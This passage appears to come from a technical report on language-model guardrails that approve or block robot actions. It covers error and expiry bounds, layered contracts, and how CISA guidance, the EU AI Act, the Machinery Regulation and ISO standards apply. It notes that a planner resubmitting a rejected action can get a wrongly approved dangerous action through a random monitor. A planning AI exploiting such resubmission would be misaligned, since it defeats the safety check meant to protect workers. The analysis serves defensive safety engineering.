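A language model can also give different answers to the same input, because the software usually picks tokens partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, although rounding differences on a busy server can still occasionally change an answer.

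This variation is dangerous if a planner may resubmit a rejected action. Suppose a model wrongly approves a dangerous action in 5 per cent of runs. If the planner submits it ten times and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one approval is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40 per cent. A rejection should therefore stand until the system has a new observation. Even then, designers should limit the number of attempts, because checking a new image of the same scene may be little different from checking the old one again.

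Running the model several times and taking the majority verdict makes the result more stable, but more accurate only if the model is usually right about that scene. A majority vote among five runs cuts the chance of a wrong approval from 30 to 16 per cent, but raises it to 68 per cent if the model wrongly approves in 60 per cent of runs.

Ravichandran and colleagues tested the effect of temperature on the model that writes RoboGuard's rules.

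| Rule-writing model | Unsafe plans executed at temperature 0 | At temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons step by step | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Writes the rules directly | 12.8% | 25.7% |

Randomness roughly doubled the failures of the model that did not reason, but even without it, that model had three times as many failures as the one that reasoned. Kohli's main tests also ran at temperature zero, and all nine models gave a wrong answer on 51 of the 1,000 items. A repeatable verdict can still be wrong, although engineers can reproduce and investigate the error more easily.

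### From error rates to invalid actions

An approved action can be invalid at use only because the approval was wrong from the start or because it was correct and has expired. Let $e$ be the share of the model's approvals that are wrong at the check, and $h$ the share of its correct approvals that expire before the action takes effect. Then

$$\Pr(\text{invalid at use} \mid \text{approved}) \;\le\; e + (1-e)h \;\le\; e + h.$$

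The first step is an inequality because a wrong approval may turn out to be harmless, for example if someone removes the ladder before the cart arrives. The bound holds whether or not errors and expiry are independent.

Suppose 2 per cent of approvals are wrong at the check and the expiry rate is 3.4 per cent, the lowest that Shraga and colleagues measured in their five simulators. An approved action then has at most a 5.4 per cent chance of being invalid at use, or 5.3 per cent with the tighter form. Whether that is tolerable depends largely on how many actions the model approves.

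| Approved actions per hour | Invalid actions, at most on average |
|---|---|
| 3,600 (one a second) | 194 an hour |
| 120 (one every 30 seconds) | 6.5 an hour |
| 1 | One every 18.5 hours |

A perfect model would remove only the 2 per cent. At one approval a second, expiry could still cause about 122 invalid actions an hour. Most of them may do no harm, and a last check at the controller may stop others. But if the designers want no more than one invalid action in 10,000 hours at 120 approvals an hour, the combined rate has to be at most one in 1.2 million. By the rule of three, showing this would take 3.6 million approved actions in a row without a failure, which is 30,000 hours of operation.

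The share of approvals that are wrong, $e$, depends on what the planner proposes, so it can't be taken directly from the miss rate in a test. For example, a model might miss 10 per cent of dangerous actions and wrongly reject 1 per cent of safe ones. If a tenth of the proposals are dangerous, about 1.1 per cent of its approvals are wrong, but this rises to about 9.2 per cent if half are dangerous. Replacing the planner can therefore change the guardrail's error rate even if the guardrail stays the same.

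Engineers have to measure the expiry rate on the model's own correct approvals. The 3.4 per cent comes from a conventional reference checker, and a language model might approve different actions, perhaps ones closer to the limit. If engineers establish a 95 per cent confidence bound for each rate, they can be only 90 per cent confident that both bounds hold. To have 95 per cent confidence in the sum of the rates, they need 97.5 per cent confidence in each bound.

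### Contracts between components

Bensalem and colleagues propose extending this kind of reasoning to a whole system through assume-guarantee contracts, in which each component guarantees a property with a stated probability as long as its assumption holds. Their example is a care-home robot told to visit three residents and bring them water if they need it.

| Layer | What it assumes | What it guarantees | Example |
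|---|---|---|---|
| User | An authorised person gave the instruction | The plan follows the instruction and the home's policies | It rejects a plan that enters a room during rest hours |
| Operational | The plan meets the user layer's guarantee | The robot acts only in conditions its designers have certified | It blocks a visit to a room where a medical procedure is under way |
| Functional | Conditions are within those limits | The robot does not collide or use too much force | It stops when a resident steps into the corridor |

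The guarantee of each layer provides the assumption of the next. If the three guarantees hold with probabilities $p_U$, $p_O$ and $p_F$, then

$$\Pr(\text{safe}) \ge p_U + p_O + p_F - 2.$$

If the three probabilities are 0.99, 0.98 and 0.999, the system is safe with a probability of at least 0.969. This bound comes from adding the failure chances of 1, 2 and 0.1 per cent, as with the error and expiry rates above. Assuming independence and multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.9692, so dropping that assumption lowers the result very little when failures are rare.

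Layers that run on the same language model may well fail together. That makes the bound pessimistic here, because three layers failing at once cause one unsafe run, but the bound counts three. But when a system relies on a backup checker to catch what another misses, shared errors make a calculation that assumes independence much too optimistic.

Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single check can cover all three layers, because the information arrives at different times. Checking the plan alone can't establish whether a room is closed, and checking the state of the room can't predict whether a resident will later step into the robot's path.

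Contracts also let engineers use a different method for each part. They can prove properties of the functional layer from a model of the robot's motion and measure the error rate of the language model in the user layer. Zheng and colleagues add that engineers may not need to reverify the whole system after an update if they can show that the new component meets the same contract. For a language model, that would mean measuring its error rate again.

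The main objection is that an assumption can fail unnoticed. In the classical form of these contracts, a false assumption voids the guarantee entirely. Suppose the robot's sensors miss a cable across the corridor. The operational layer classifies the conditions as acceptable, and the functional layer relies on that classification. Every layer reports normal operation, but the calculated 0.969 no longer applies to that corridor.

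If engineers know how often an assumption fails, they can subtract that rate from the bound. Unnoticed failures 3 per cent of the time would lower the bound from 0.969 to 0.939. But engineers would have to measure the rate in the conditions where the robot will work, and it can change afterwards.

Bensalem and colleagues propose contracts that weaken gradually, so that a small violation of an assumption causes only a small loss of the guarantee. This requires measuring the size of a violation. That is simple for speed or distance, but they acknowledge that nobody has a suitable measure for the meaning of a plan or a scene. They also say that standard statistical theory does not apply directly, because each step of a language model's run depends on the earlier ones. They present their bounds as a target for certification, not yet as usable certificates, and limit the proposal to systems that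 plan slowly enough to wait for the checks.

Monitors can detect some broken assumptions while the robot runs, such as a failed camera or a dark corridor. They cannot directly detect that the language model is missing twice as many hazards as it did in tests, because each miss produces an approval that looks like any other. Engineers can discover the change by comparing a sample of approvals with what was in the scene, but only after the robot has acted on them.

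## What safety standards and regulators ask

Most safety rules apply to a safety function whatever technology performs it, and few mention language models. Engineers must therefore determine whether a language model is allowed to perform the function, what evidence they need to provide, and whether the rule covers the time between the check and the action. Laws bind manufacturers, but engineering standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, and agency guidance is advisory.

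### Advice against language models in safety decisions

The plainest statement about language models is in an advisory document, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with partner agencies in the US and six other countries. It covers operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as dams, water treatment plants and traffic signals. According to its table of risks, AI such as LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because it may be too unreliable to make critical decisions independently and can produce plausible but false information.

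The agencies use "safety" to mean physical safety, so their advice applies directly to a guardrail that decides whether a conveyor may restart. The advice does not distinguish between a model that releases actions and one that can only stop them. The agencies' reasons seem stronger against the first, because its errors set machinery in motion. But they also warn that false alarms can distract operators and cause accidents, so a model that can only stop the machine can also cause harm.

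CISA recommends testing in stages, first on simple test systems, then on realistic ones with real hardware, and only then in the working plant. Operators should also know which states the AI tends to fail in, and how many false alarms it raises compared with the number of real problems. The road-damage test of Runwal and colleagues' observer showed why that comparison matters.

The guidance treats timing as a question of latency, warning that AI may be too slow for some control processes. Partly for this reason, it advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. Waiting for human confirmation can make a stale approval more likely. If a person takes two minutes to confirm a restart, the line may change during that time. The guidance sets no limit on how old an observation may be when the action takes effect.

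### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on systems it classes as high-risk, but does not bar language models from safety functions. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product or a safety component of one, and if product law also requires an outside body to assess that product.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems that serve only convenience or efficiency do not qualify unless their failure would be dangerous. A guardrail that stops a cart from driving past an occupied ladder qualifies because its purpose is to reduce a risk to people.

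*Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout its life. The system's instructions must state that level and how the manufacturer measured it. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this. The Article sets no minimum score, so the manufacturer has to justify the level it chooses.

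Article 15 does not mention latency or the age of the input. Engineers normally measure accuracy by comparing the model's verdict with what the image shows. By that measure, a model could be 99 per cent accurate even if a quarter of its correct approvals expired before the cart acted on them.

The Act also requires that people can oversee a high-risk system. Nobody can review each verdict in time when a guardrail answers in half a second, so in practice oversight would have to mean setting limits in advance, watching for patterns of errors and being able to stop the machine.

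These duties apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, including safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas and electricity, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. But the Act puts cars, drones and now machinery in a separate group, to which Article 15 does not apply directly. Their own safety laws have to include the requirements instead. For example, Article 15 will directly bind the maker of a guardrail for a water plant, but will apply to a warehouse cart only through the law on machinery.

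Systems on the market before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. Replacing the language model in a guardrail could well count as such a change, because the old error rates would no longer apply, but the Regulation does not address that case.

### The Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, contains older and more concrete rules on timing. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to a document from the Northern Ireland Assembly. The AI requirements will follow in detailed rules, which the European Commission must adopt and which must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, points out in its commentary *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that the practical effect depends on what those rules contain.

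Several existing requirements already bear on a guardrail. The right-hand column below is an inference, because the Regulation does not discuss language models.

| Requirement for the machine | Consequence for a language-model guardrail |
|---|---|
| If operators cannot make sure that the danger zone is empty, the control system prevents a start while someone is in it, or the machine gives a warning and time to leave | An approval based on an older image is not enough to show that the zone is empty at the start |
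| If part of a protective device fails, the machine stops or cannot start | A parallel observer that crashes has to stop the machine |
| After a network failure, protective devices keep working or give a stop command | A machine that depends on a remote model for protection has to stop when the connection fails |
| Stop controls have priority over start controls | A late approval must not override a stop |

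The second requirement is a problem for parallel observers, because an observer that has crashed looks the same as one that has detected no danger. To meet it, the observer would have to send a regular signal that it is working, and the machine would have to stop if the signal stopped. A blocking gate meets the requirement more easily, because the machine already waits for the gate's approval before acting.

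The Regulation also requires protective devices to be far enough from the danger. If a worker walks at 1.6 m/s and the machine stops 0.3 seconds after a light beam detects them, the beam has to be at least 48 centimetres from the moving parts. If a camera and a language model replace the beam and add 2 seconds to the stopping time, they have to detect the worker at least 3.7 metres away.

Locked guards avoid the timing problem. If a person could reach a moving part before it stops, the guard has to stay locked until the danger is over. Nobody can enter during that time, so the check that nobody is inside remains valid. In a factory, locking the gate may therefore be better than using a faster model.

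The Regulation allows machine learning in safety functions, but some systems need an outside assessment. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" among those that must have one. It is debatable whether this category includes a language model that learned its behaviour in training but no longer changes. If the category excludes such a model, the manufacturer may be able to assess the guardrail without an outside body, and the guardrail may then also fall outside the AI Act's high-risk class.

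### Standards for aircraft and cars

ASTM F3269 is a voluntary standard for aircraft with functions too complex to certify in the usual way. It uses the run time assurance pattern that Hobbs and colleagues describe, so most of the evidence has to concern the monitor and the fallback. A language model fits this pattern well as the complex function. Using it as the monitor would put the component that is hardest to verify in the role that needs the strongest evidence. The monitor also has to switch to the fallback while recovery is still possible.

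EU law now requires the European Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes rules on AI safety components in aviation. The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. EASA's work so far has concentrated on systems that assist people or work alongside them, so it is less help with a model that overrides a flight controller by itself.

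ISO 26262 does not rule out learned components, but its methods assume software that engineers can specify and test against requirements. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for AI and, like ISO 26262, is not a law. It calls for a structured argument supported by evidence about the training data, the tests and the system's behaviour in use.

ISO 26262 uses the fault-tolerant time interval to limit how long a system can take to detect and handle a fault. A model that works as designed but misreads a scene has no fault in this sense. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from such performance limits. A stale approval fits neither category neatly, since the model may have read its image correctly. Engineers could treat it as a shortcoming of the whole system, because the system's design lets the car act on an old image.

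### Adding an observer to a certified machine

Suppose a developer adds a vision-language observer to a certified warehouse cart made by another company. The cart has a laser scanner that stops it before it hits an obstacle, and a speed limit of 1 m/s. The observer checks for people on ladders and signals the cart to slow down when it detects one. The developer can leave the scanner and speed limit unchanged, or raise the limit to 2 m/s, relying on the observer's warnings.

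A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The safety case relies on the observer only in the second version. The table applies the rules to both versions, and its legal conclusions are inferences.

| | Safety case does not rely on the observer | Safety case relies on the observer |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed | The observer cannot disable or delay the scanner, and its false alarms create no new hazard | The observer also catches enough hazards, early enough |
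| Machinery Regulation | Probably not a substantial modification | Probably a substantial modification, so the developer takes on the manufacturer's duties |
| ISO 26262, for a similar change to a car | Ordinary quality management may be enough if the observer cannot interfere with safety functions | The observer has to meet the requirements for the hazard it controls |
| CISA's guidance | Less directly against the advice | Directly against the advice |

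Under the Machinery Regulation, a substantial modification is a change that the manufacturer did not plan and that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require additional protection, such as a protective device that requires changes to the safety control system. Raising the speed limit increases the risk, and the observer is the device meant to control it. The developer then has to carry out the required assessment and declare, on its sole responsibility, that the modified cart complies with the law.

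The evidence would have to cover recognition distance as well as accuracy. In the earlier warehouse example, a cart moving at 2 m/s needs 5 metres to stop, including the distance it travels during the 1.5-second wait for a verdict. Tests of how well the model recognises ladders at 3 metres would therefore not support the higher speed limit.

Keeping the scanner and the speed limit is good engineering, but it does not exempt the observer from the AI Act. The Act's definition of a safety component depends on intended purpose and on the danger from failure. If the developer sells the observer as a way to prevent injuries, it may be a safety component even though the cart's safety case does not rely on it. An observer sold only to reduce delays could also qualify if its false alarms made the cart brake so hard that the load fell off.

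People may also come to rely on the observer, whatever the safety case assumes. CISA warns that operators who rely too much on AI can miss safety information that the AI has missed, and can lose the skills they need to work without it. The AI Act requires that people who oversee a high-risk system be able to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it.

Suppose supervisors used to notice 90 per cent of dangerous situations, and the observer catches 80 per cent. If the supervisors stay equally alert and the two miss situations independently, only 2 per cent get past both. But if the supervisors relax and notice only 40 per cent of the situations that the observer misses, 12 per cent get past both, which is worse than the 10 per cent that supervisors missed on their own. In this example the observer improves safety only if supervisors still catch more than half of what it misses.

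The Tempe crash, in which the operator was looking at her phone, shows how human supervision can fail. A developer who claims that an observer is only an extra layer should therefore measure how people behave with and without it. CISA recommends that operators learn to check AI outputs against other sensors or their own senses. Regular shifts without the observer could also help preserve operators' skills, though the developer would have to show that the cart is safe enough without it.

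### Where a freshness rule could fit

Shraga and colleagues' freshness contract requires an observation time, an expiry rule and a fallback for every approval. Neither CISA's guidance nor the EU requirements described above include this combination, but it could be added to both. The table is an inference from the existing texts.

| Part of the contract | Existing requirement it could extend | What a new rule would add |
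|---|---|---|
| Recorded observation time | The AI Act's requirement for automatic logs, and CISA's example of a log with timestamps, inputs and outputs | The time when the sensor took the observation and the time when the action took effect |
| Expiry rule | Article 15, which calls for ways to measure accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics" | The maximum age of an approval, and the share of approvals that expire before use |
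| Fallback | Article 15 on fail-safe plans, the Machinery Regulation on stopping, and CISA's advice to return to non-AI control when AI performs badly | The action to take when an approval is late or expired |

For factory machines, the most practical place to address stale approvals is probably the AI rules that the European Commission still has to adopt under the Machinery Regulation. These could require manufacturers to state a maximum age for approvals, explain how they chose it, and test that the machine uses its fallback once an approval passes that age. Harmonised standards, which are voluntary but recognised by the EU, could then give methods for particular types of machine. A product that follows them counts as meeting the legal requirements they cover.

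A single legal limit for all machines would work badly, for the same reason that a fixed timeout does. Each manufacturer would instead have to derive its own limit from how quickly the plant can change and how long its fallback takes. For semantic hazards, the manufacturer would also need evidence of how quickly scenes become dangerous.
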